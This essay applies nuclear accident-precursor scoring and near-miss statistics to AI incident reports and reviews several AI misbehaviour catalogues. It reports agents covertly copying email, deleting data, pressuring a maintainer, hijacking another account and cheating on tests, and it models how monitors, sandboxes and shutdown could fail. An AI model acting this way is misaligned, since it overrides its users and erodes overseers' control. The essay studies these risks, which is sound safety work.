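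Federal rules require nuclear plants to report certain kinds of events. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), staff at the Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria. They keep emergency shutdowns with complications, faults that can start an accident (such as losing power from the grid) and failures of important safety equipment. They can also keep any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This step removes about 85% of reports without any calculation.

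An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining report. A rough worst-case calculation is often enough to rule out the event as a precursor. If not, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which contains event trees. An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. Some branches end in a safe shutdown and others in core damage. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for example by setting a broken pump's chance of failure to 1, and recalculates the chance of core damage. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

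The score depends on the kind of event. If something happened that could start an accident, the score is the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that had failed. If equipment was broken while the plant ran normally, the score is the extra probability that built up in the meantime:

added probability = (yearly chance with the equipment broken − normal yearly chance) × years it was broken

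Suppose a failed emergency generator raises the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. If nobody notices for three months, the fault adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. If a test reveals it after five days, it adds about 1 in 1.8 million.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds for these scores. The counts in the table come from Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the NRC's list of every significant precursor.

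| Label | Probability of core damage | Events, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 | 74 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | 0 (the last was in 2002) |

An event that could start an accident must also score higher than a lasting loss of normal cooling would at the same plant. This raises the threshold at many plants and keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

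In 2024 plants sent in 165 reports. The first screening removed 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24, or about one for every 18 reports. A tenth came from an inspection of a failed generator for which the plant had issued no report. (NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026.)

One of the rejected reports was about a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The reactor shut down automatically, part of the plant lost grid power, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's own threshold of 18 in a million.

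Hunter found no significant trend in the yearly number of precursors, but that number is a poor measure of risk. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Each carried about 67 times the average risk of the other 72. A manager who tracked only the number of precursors could miss a year in which the risk rose sharply.

### When two safeguards share a cause

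Suppose a reactor shuts down and loses its normal water supply. Core damage now requires three more failures. Pump A must fail, which happens once in 100 attempts. Pump B must fail, which happens once in 50. The operators must also fail to restore the normal supply in time, which happens once in 10. The probability of disaster given this event is:

P(core damage) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(operators fail, given that both pumps failed)

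If the three failures are independent, the probability of all three is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The event is a precursor, but far from an important one.

Now suppose both pumps draw from the same tank, and one time in 200 debris from the tank blocks them both. Each pump is as reliable as before, but debris now causes half of A's failures and a quarter of B's. The chance that both fail is 0.005 from debris, plus about 0.000075 from separate faults. Multiplying by the operators' 0.1 gives a chance of core damage of about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The shared tank has made core damage 25 times as likely, so the event now counts as important.

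Each pump's test record would look the same in both cases. The cases differ in the second factor, the chance that B fails if A has failed, which is now about one in two instead of one in 50.

In 1975, resin beads at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin leaked from water-treatment equipment into a storage tank and clogged the intakes of the emergency pumps, both the electric ones and the steam-driven one. The NRC scored the event at 3 in 100.

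Unrelated faults can also overlap. One pump may be broken for three months while another is out of action for half of that time. Analysts search up to a year of the plant's other reports for such overlaps. They can still miss some, because plants do not usually have to report one failed unit when its backup works.

### The 1977 warning at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9% of full power when a false signal cut the water to one of its steam generators. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that pressure then rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. The operators shut the reactor down, but coolant kept escaping through the valve, and within six minutes the remaining coolant had reached its boiling point.

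Operators judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. With the valve open, that level rose to its maximum even though the reactor was losing water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing that water. After more than 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

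On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A control-room light showed that the valve had been signalled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They too saw the pressuriser filling up, and they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. The core would have survived if the operators had not cut the flow, but much of it was badly damaged.

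By then Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse event, and several people had seen the danger. Dunn (1978), a manager at Babcock & Wilcox, called the possibility of operators stopping the emergency pumps too early "a serious concern" in an internal memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. He added that the Davis-Besse event might well have damaged the core if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar worries. Nobody passed the warnings on to the other plants before the accident.

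The event's label may have contributed, since an NRC digest listed it under "valve malfunctions", which was accurate but left out the operators' mistake. The plant's recorded repairs also dealt with equipment. The staff installed a missing relay in the valve's control circuit, monitored for false signals and planned more alarms. An operator elsewhere would not have learned from any of this to leave the pumps running.

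The NRC scored the Davis-Besse event only after the Three Mile Island accident, since the programme's first major report came out in 1982. The event scored 1 in 1,000, just enough to count as a significant precursor. The NRC's list has 36 significant precursors from before Three Mile Island, and 29 of them scored higher, so someone reading from the highest score down would have reached Davis-Besse late. But one person could study all 36 events from those ten years, so in 1978 the scores would have been useful for deciding what to read, though not for predicting which accident would come next.

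The NRC's event tree for Davis-Besse also leaves out the error that ruined the core at Three Mile Island, where operators turned down emergency pumps that were working properly. The tree has branches for whether the pumps were available and whether an operator closed the second valve.

### Do the scores match the accidents?

If the scores are right, their sum should roughly equal the expected number of core-damage accidents. The scores of the 36 significant precursors before Three Mile Island add up to about 0.96, and there was one accident. The scores of the 21 since then add up to about 0.11, and there have been no accidents.

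This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. With a single accident, the true expected number could have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Analysts also scored the early events in hindsight, when they knew from the accident that stuck valves and misleading instruments could be deadly. The NRC says the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events.

Two events account for 0.7 of the 0.96. In 1978, a power failure in the instruments at Rancho Seco in California led operators to believe that the steam generators had enough water when they were running dry. The NRC scored this event at 3 in 10. In 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that destroyed control cables and knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling. That event has the highest score on the list, 4 in 10. Yet most of the NRC's plant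 models still leave out fires that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge that part of the risk separately.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the thinnest point, according to the NRC, only about 9.5 millimetres of stainless-steel lining remained. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold back the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant.

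The emergency systems that should have responded might also have failed. Debris might have clogged the sump from which they would have recirculated water, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while recirculating it. The NRC's analysts combined these problems into a score of 6 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure for the Waterford fire. Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors on the NRC's list, including the most recent.

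There had been signs of the leak for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. Staff saw reddish-brown deposits but thought the coolers themselves were rusting. The owner, FirstEnergy, later said that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". The event was a precursor long before anybody could have scored it, because each sign looked like a minor maintenance problem.

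*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry judged severe corrosion of the lid unlikely, because workers would find a leak before it did much damage, and the NRC agreed. They had identified the right sequence of events but trusted too much that workers would catch the leak. An event tree with the same assumption would also have rated the accident unlikely.

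### Estimating crashes from near-crashes

Road-safety researchers can estimate the chance of a crash without listing any safeguards. They measure how close vehicles came to each other, often by the time to collision. This is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction, and it is zero in a crash.

Near misses alone do not show how likely a crash is, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and extreme observations, supplies a way to get from one to the other. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version. Researchers keep only the encounters below some time to collision and fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below it they fell. They then extend the curve to zero:

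chance that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξ × u ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the cut-off in seconds, σ describes how widely the near misses are spread, and ξ describes how quickly the extreme ones thin out. A year's crashes follow by scaling up:

crashes per year = near misses seen × chance that each is a crash × (hours in a year ÷ hours watched)

Suppose cameras watch a junction for 100 hours and record 50 encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. If σ is 0.25 and ξ is −0.1, the chance that such an encounter ends in a crash is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 9,500. At that rate, the junction would have about 0.46 crashes a year.

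ξ is hard to estimate. If it were −0.05, the forecast would be about 3.5 crashes a year, more than seven times as many. The two curves hardly differ over the range the cameras recorded. One predicts that 1.4 of the 50 encounters would come within 0.75 seconds and the other predicts 1.9, a difference too small to detect in 100 hours of film.

Other researchers divide the observations into blocks and fit a related curve to the worst value in each. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) uses this approach to predict crashes for individual vehicles in real time. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes both approaches.

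*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested a model using sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. The researchers had no reliable crash records for the roads they studied, so they fitted the model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. For six sites, they predicted how many near misses would fall below each of several limits, from 0.9 seconds down to 0.2. The predictions were mostly too high, and some of the real counts fell outside the model's margins of error. The researchers considered the estimates reasonable.

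Even a perfect result would have tested the curve only down to 0.2 seconds. Extending it from there to zero assumes that crashes are just closer near misses, which is the common-cause hypothesis from the accident-pyramid debate. But a driver who has fallen asleep does not brake at all, and his crash may have no near misses leading up to it.

### What each method would need from AI reports

The near-crash method needs a continuous measure of closeness to disaster, a value at which disaster occurs, and enough near misses to fit a curve. In aviation, radar tracks provide all three, and a distance of zero between aircraft is a collision.

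AI incidents rarely have a similar measure. One possible exception is the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. An investigator could record what share of the file an agent copied to an outside computer before somebody cut the connection, with 100% meaning that the model escaped. But fitting a curve would require many attempted thefts, and a developer with that many would have more urgent work to do.

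The NRC's method needs a list of safeguards, a failure probability for each and knowledge of which ones share a cause. AI developers can at least write the list. For example, suppose an agent acts outside its permissions, and the feared outcome is loss of control. Three safeguards remain:

- **Detection:** a monitor or a person notices in time.
- **Containment:** the sandbox, network limits and restricted credentials keep the agent from operating anywhere else.
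- **Shutdown:** operators stop the agent, including any copies.

The table follows each path through the tree, using invented numbers. Detection fails 10% of the time and containment fails 5% of the time. Operators who have noticed an agent can always stop it while it is contained, but once it has spread they fail to stop it 2% of the time.

| Detected? | Contained? | Shut down? | Result | Probability |
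|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators stop it early | 0.855 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Operators stop it after it has spread | 0.0441 |
| Yes | No | No | Loss of control | 0.0009 |
| No | Yes | Nobody tries | The agent stays confined, but nobody knows what it did | 0.095 |
| No | No | Nobody tries | Loss of control | 0.005 |

The two bad paths add up to 0.0059, or about 1 in 170. Multiplying the three failure rates would give 1 in 10,000, which is far too low because it assumes that shutdown could still work when detection fails. About 85% of the risk comes from the path where detection fails. In this example, cutting shutdown failures by 90% would reduce the risk by only 14%, whereas halving detection failures would reduce it by about 42%.

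If such a tree had real numbers, a reviewer could use it to compare an agent's blocked escape attempt with an unnoticed use of someone's password, but several of those numbers are missing.

| Number needed | Can anyone supply it? |
|---|---|
| How often agents exceed their permissions | Partly. Developers can count the cases in their logs that they recognise. |
| Chance that detection fails | Partly. Testers can plant known violations and count how many the monitors miss. **Nobody can supply it** for an agent that hides its actions in a way the testers did not think of. |
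| Chance that containment fails | Partly. Testers can set today's models to attack a copy of the sandbox. **Nobody can supply it** for a more capable model that does not exist yet. |
| Chance that shutdown fails | **Nobody can supply it** for an agent already running on other people's computers. Drills on a developer's own machines test an easier case. |
| How far the failures share a cause | **Nobody can supply it.** |
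| Chance that the agent goes on after its first unauthorised act | **Nobody can supply it.** |

Shared causes may be the most serious problem. A developer might use one copy of a model to monitor another. If the model tends to treat borrowing a password as acceptable, the agent may take one and the monitor may allow it. The agent's own judgment and the monitor would then fail together, like the pumps at Kewaunee, even if each had done well when tested separately.

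The last row has no real equivalent in a reactor. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown, so the core overheats if all the cooling fails, whereas an agent may stop on its own. In OpenAI's API-key case, the agent gave its answer and stopped, and nothing in the published account suggests that a safeguard halted it. If one such agent in 100 would have gone on to seek more access, the 0.0059 falls to 0.000059. That would change the event from a significant precursor to an ordinary one on the NRC's scale, so its classification depends on a fraction that nobody has measured.

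The people who make the guesses may also have an interest in the result. A developer's staff who assume that monitors catch 99% of violations will rarely find a serious precursor. People with no obvious reason to lie can also be too optimistic, as the industry and its regulator were at Davis-Besse when both believed that somebody would spot a leak in time.

Reviewers could still use the tree without the probabilities. The NRC discards most of its reports with a plain list of criteria, and a reviewer of AI incidents could likewise record which safeguards an event got past and which were still in place. If two agents had the same access and aims, the one that got past both detection and containment came closer to disaster than the one that got past detection alone. Without the probabilities, though, the tree cannot rank an agent that escaped its sandbox but was noticed at once against one that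 stayed inside and went unnoticed for months.

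## Sorting AI reports by what the system did

Reviewers can't score AI incidents the way the NRC scores reactor faults, because nobody has the necessary failure rates, but they can still sort reports by what the system did. They look for behaviour that would matter in a catastrophe, such as disobeying an order, getting around a restriction, taking access that nobody granted or hiding what happened, and ignore how much damage the event caused. This rule excludes the Florida case and keeps the API-key case.

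A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 shows what the rule can catch. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that after its context (the text it was working from) was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email, so a scale of realised harm would put the case at the very bottom. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions. If that is right, other models with similar training might do the same.

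### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried this kind of sorting on a large scale. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the system's users or developers intend. They also counted behaviour that met only half the definition, such as openly ignoring an order, because it might be a precursor to scheming.

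Mylius also built the MIT tracker, but for this project he and his colleagues avoided news-based databases. They argue that reporters favour stories with a human victim or measurable damage, and found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What remains |
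|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collects posts about AI that contain a suspicious or alarmed word, plus an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | A cheap language model discards posts that have nothing to do with scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model reads the text and images and gives a score from 0 to 9; posts with at least 5 stay | 895 posts |
| Merging | The researchers combine posts about the same event and remove laboratory tests | 698 incidents |

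The search used more than 1,000 keywords. Some suggest scheming, such as "sabotage" and "without permission", and others only express alarm, such as "yikes". Posts also had to include an image or a shared chat. This requirement matters most, because it gives a reviewer some record of what the system did as well as the user's opinion of it.

The researchers told the cheap model to keep any post it was unsure about, but it still removed 94.6% of all posts. Their evaluation covers only the stronger model, so it does not show how many genuine cases the cheap model removed.

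Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, did the scoring. The researchers gave it a written scale, which the table summarises.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is still plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
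| 6 | Strong evidence of limited behaviour, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of a multi-step misaligned plan or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An AI agent proposed a change to the library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind. The harm was to one man's reputation, but the agent had responded to a refusal by putting public pressure on the person who refused, and a more capable agent might do that to someone with a more important decision to make.

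Thirty incidents scored 7 or 8, about one every five days, so a single reviewer could investigate each of them properly. For this purpose, the scale's weakness is that it combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. If a user described an agent copying itself to an outside server but attached no proof, the post would score 2 at most, while a clear screenshot of a coding agent lying about having saved a file can score 5. Separate scores would be better, because a reviewer should message the person who posted a frightening claim without evidence but can just file a well-documented small lie.

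The model also scored each post for harm, from none to catastrophic, but this score did not directly affect which posts were kept. Harm may still have influenced the main score a little, because the researchers wrote in their instructions that they were most interested in behaviour that did real harm or that nobody had yet seen outside a laboratory. Another score measured how new the behaviour would be to safety researchers. This is a sensible precaution against looking only for familiar dangers, a mistake the foreword to Wohlstetter's book warned about.

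### Fakes and duplicates

Anyone can edit a screenshot, and the researchers relied mostly on the scoring model to catch fakes. They instructed it to reject jokes, advertising, role-play and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour. They also told it to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two, and to assume an error when it could not tell scheming from an ordinary error. The researchers regard links to shared chats as impossible to fake, but many of the cases involve coding agents, whose sessions usually appear as screenshots.

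A model can judge whether a picture of a conversation looks plausible, but a careful forger would make it plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some fakes may have got through. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines and nobody verifies each report. The comparison is fair for spotting patterns, but before acting on a single case, somebody would have to contact the user, as the researchers suggest.

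Duplicates were a larger problem, because alarming stories spread. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about the same event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails. The researchers first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, leaving 809 groups. They then merged groups that involved the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days, if the wording was at least slightly similar, leaving 690.

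This second merging sometimes combined separate incidents, such as six posts in which different users described different cases of Claude deleting data. The researchers therefore checked every group of three or more posts and ended up with 698 incidents. They call this step manual, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

At least one correction seems to have gone wrong. The researchers split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents, although by their own description two of the posts concern the deletion of one database, two concern the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' mishaps. The database deletion also appears to date from July 2025, three months before the collection began. A few such mistakes hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the researchers counted events by when people posted about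 them, not when they happened.

### How far the scorers agreed

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, which counts as "substantial" agreement and is far above the 0.31 that two experts reached on harm severity in the MIT pilot. The researchers averaged the two scores for each post, after a discussion if the scores were more than two points apart, and compared the averages with scores from nine language models. Opus 4.6 came closest, with a kappa of 0.77. It was also the most consistent across three scorings of the same post. Averaging its scores with another model's did not help.

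Behaviour may well be easier to rate than harm, but the choice of posts also made a high kappa more likely. The researchers picked some posts that they thought showed each kind of behaviour and others that they thought showed none. Suppose half the 52 posts deserved a 1 and half a 6. If two raters scored at random in those proportions, the squared difference between their scores would average 12.5. With a kappa of 0.70, it would average 30% of that, or 3.75, so their scores would typically differ by nearly two points.

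A gap of two points would matter a great deal near the cut-off. If all the posts deserved a 4, 5 or 6 in equal numbers, the average squared disagreement expected by chance would be only 1.33, and raters who were typically one point apart would get a kappa of 0.25. Most of the Centre's incidents are in this range, with 516 of the 698 scoring exactly 5. If the model had been one point stricter throughout, only 182 incidents would have remained. The total therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, while a small change in strictness would affect the 30 highest-scoring cases much less.

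### Why the count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose about 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that became incidents almost tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%.

Chance cannot explain a rise this large. The researchers estimate growth of about 47% a month over the whole period, or roughly 27% a month after adjusting for the growing number of posts about scheming and complaints about AI. The lower estimate is still highly significant. The same model scored every post, so a change of scorer did not cause the rise. But several explanations remain that do not involve AI systems becoming more inclined to scheme.

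More people may have been using agents. The number of screened posts is a poor measure of agent use because it also includes complaints about ordinary chatbots, which have few chances to delete a file or overstep their permissions. If posts about agents rose from 2,000 a month to 10,000 while posts about chatbots rose from 29,000 to 43,000, the total would rise 1.7-fold, from 31,000 to 53,000. If 3.2% of the agent posts and none of the chatbot posts counted as incidents, incidents would rise from 64 to 320. These invented figures reproduce both of the Centre's results without any change in how often agents misbehave.

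New models are another possible explanation. OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and several others in between. Newer models can work for longer without help, which gives them more opportunities to overstep, even if each action is no riskier than before. The researchers say they lack the exposure figures needed to distinguish this from a greater tendency to scheme.

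People may also have changed what they post. The comparison with 1.7-fold growth rules out a simple increase in talk about scheming, but it doesn't rule out better evidence in the posts. If more users began to share full records of what their agents had done, a larger share of posts would reach a score of 5. A famous case can also prompt others to describe their own, and the story of Yue's emails spread during the final month of the collection.

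Some of the incidents are probably ordinary errors. A user asked a Google coding agent to clear a cache, and it erased a whole drive that held years of photographs. Another coding agent deleted a company's entire online infrastructure and two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misread instructions may explain such cases better than any hidden aim. They concede the same about most of the incidents that did the worst damage, so ranking their cases by harm would give a very different order from ranking them by evidence of scheming.

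If errors made up a constant share of the incidents, they would inflate the total without changing the trend. However, the share may have changed. The scoring rules treat a chatbot's invented fact as a mundane error, but when an agent acts on a similar mistake, the result can look like disobedience. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore cause more errors to be counted as incidents.

Whether the system's intent matters depends on the catastrophe. An agent that destroys a power company's control software by mistake does as much damage as one that does it deliberately, so the erased drive is a good precursor of that kind of catastrophe. For loss of control, a reviewer needs cases where the system persisted against resistance or concealed its actions. The Centre has some of these too. One agent, whose operator had withdrawn its access to a chat service, took over another agent's account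 and kept posting. Another reportedly pretended for seven hours to be a different model that it had failed to start.

### The Observatory's later totals

The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Centre's findings. It recorded 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

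The total stood at 1,664 on 9 August. Sina's headline and other press reports give this as the total for 2026 alone, but the body of Sina's article does not say when the count began.

June's figure is the most informative of these because it averages 5.3 a day, half the March peak. People are very unlikely to have halved their use of agents in that time, and the models they had in March were still available. Developers may have fixed faults in a few popular products, or users may have tired of posting about them. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, became public in July and gave people a new reason to report strange behaviour. Swings of this size suggest that a doubling in one month is weak evidence that the danger has doubled.

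Changes in the mix of incidents may be more useful than changes in the total. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the Observatory found a growing share of cases in its more serious categories, particularly for deception and departures from what users wanted. Increased use alone would leave the proportions of minor and serious cases unchanged. But better evidence from users could also produce this shift, since the score partly measures evidence.

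The Observatory can find only what users notice and choose to publish on X. Software developers posted most of this year's cases, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. A nurse or bank clerk is less likely to recognise an AI tool's odd behaviour as important, and may have a duty of confidentiality. Covert behaviour is even harder to find, because users have no evidence to post when an agent hides its actions well.

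### METR's scale of overreach and deception

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on sources much closer to the developers. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it unusually direct access to unpublished information.

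METR rates each incident separately for overreach and for deception. In its June progress report, METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources not meant for it. Deception covers whatever the agent did to avoid being caught or to conceal evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected.

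Each scale has four tiers, which METR defines by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. For overreach, it considers how hard the same action would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the deception would be to discover reliably.

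METR's scales for overreach and deception come close to recording which safeguards an event got past, without needing a probability for any of them. An agent that cheats on a test in a way that would fool a careful reviewer gets a high rating for deception, even if nothing depended on the test. The scales also help with two events that the event tree could not rank, an escape noticed at once and a violation hidden for months. METR can rate the escape high on overreach and the violation high on deception, and a reviewer can see both ratings.

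Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if somebody had applied it.

That conclusion is sound for these 44 cases, but it may not hold for incidents outside the catalogue, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in it. METR recognises that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to share.

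METR also marks incidents that came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning copies of itself running without permission. It judged that the agents' observed abilities fell well short of keeping such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. The assessment covered February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The selection also limits what anyone can infer from the numbers. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Twenty-four came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three in a post by OpenAI. Comparing companies by the number of entries would therefore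 penalise Anthropic for publishing more than its rivals.

Public accounts of these cases often lack detail, which makes the cases harder to grade. The grades also need caution because METR used Opus 4.7 as the grader, and seven of the incidents involve that model. People set the tiers and wrote the grading rules, but a model might be lenient towards behaviour it is inclined to produce.

### What the Agent Incident Registry records

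The X posts and METR's cases are hard to compare because each collection describes its incidents differently. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), at the software company Anaconda, tried to put public reports about agents into one format in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, the press and existing incident databases. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them.

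The registry leaves out deepfakes and biased outputs, which make up much of the general databases. For each event, the curators fill in a fixed set of fields: who or what acted, how independently the system was working, what it could do, what triggered the event, which part of the system it came through, what followed, and how any safeguard responded. They also include a quotation from the source and mark as unknown any point the source does not settle.

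The most useful field for triage records whether a system caused harm or was only shown to be capable of it. In July 2025 an agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's data, but nobody documented a real victim. General databases might list both as incidents, whereas the registry shows that the first caused a loss without an attacker and the second exposed a weakness that an attacker could have used.

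The curators also record how each event came to light, and this largely determines whether it involved harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed in a vendor's product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 38% involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as the risk of using an agent, because it mainly reflects how many records came from each route. Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Among generative systems that acted themselves, harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistants' records are probably demonstrations, and the autonomous systems have many more reports from real use. One website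 supplied 75 of the 336 records in this group, and none of those 75 involved harm.

The registry can be compared with InjecAgent without using rates. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 cases that test whether planted instructions will hijack an agent. All of the cases involve an attacker, and they cover three of the 12 parts of a system where the registry records events. A developer whose agents passed every case would learn nothing about the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker, which are the ones most like loss of control.

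Yet only five of those 92 did no harm, which is strangely few if near misses are as common as they are in aviation or hospitals. This is probably because an agent's unprompted misbehaviour rarely reaches a court, a security advisory or a newspaper unless it has caused harm. The curators recorded harm and behaviour separately, but most of their sources had already filtered the events by harm.

The fields that matter most for judging how close an event came to disaster are also the ones most often empty. Too few sources gave the agent's level of access, or what happened when it met a safeguard, so the curators left both out of their statistical analysis. In 113 records, they marked it as debatable whether the agent had acted at all. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement like the Centre's 0.70.

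Developers could fill many of these gaps from their own logs. Financial Express reports that OpenAI said in September it would publish cases of misbehaviour soon after observing them, even before fixing the cause. In one of its first cases, an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. Because the model was unreleased, users could not have reported this on X. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, citing 80 loss-of-control incidents. No court has yet tested the state's claims, but METR had found only three OpenAI cases in public documents.

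METR has since called for independent investigations of serious cases. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active.

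## How many false alarms come with each true warning

A reviewer who sorts AI reports by what the system did will still flag many that turn out to be false alarms. The number depends partly on how accurately the reviewer sorts, but mostly on how rare true precursors are among the reports.

Three numbers decide the result. The base rate is the share of true precursors among all reports. Sensitivity is the share of those precursors that a triage system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other reports that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule combines them into precision, the share of flagged reports that are true precursors:

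precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 100,000 reports arrive in a year and 10 of them are true precursors. A triage system with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. Investigators therefore have to read about 1,009 reports to find 9 true precursors, or about 112 for each one.

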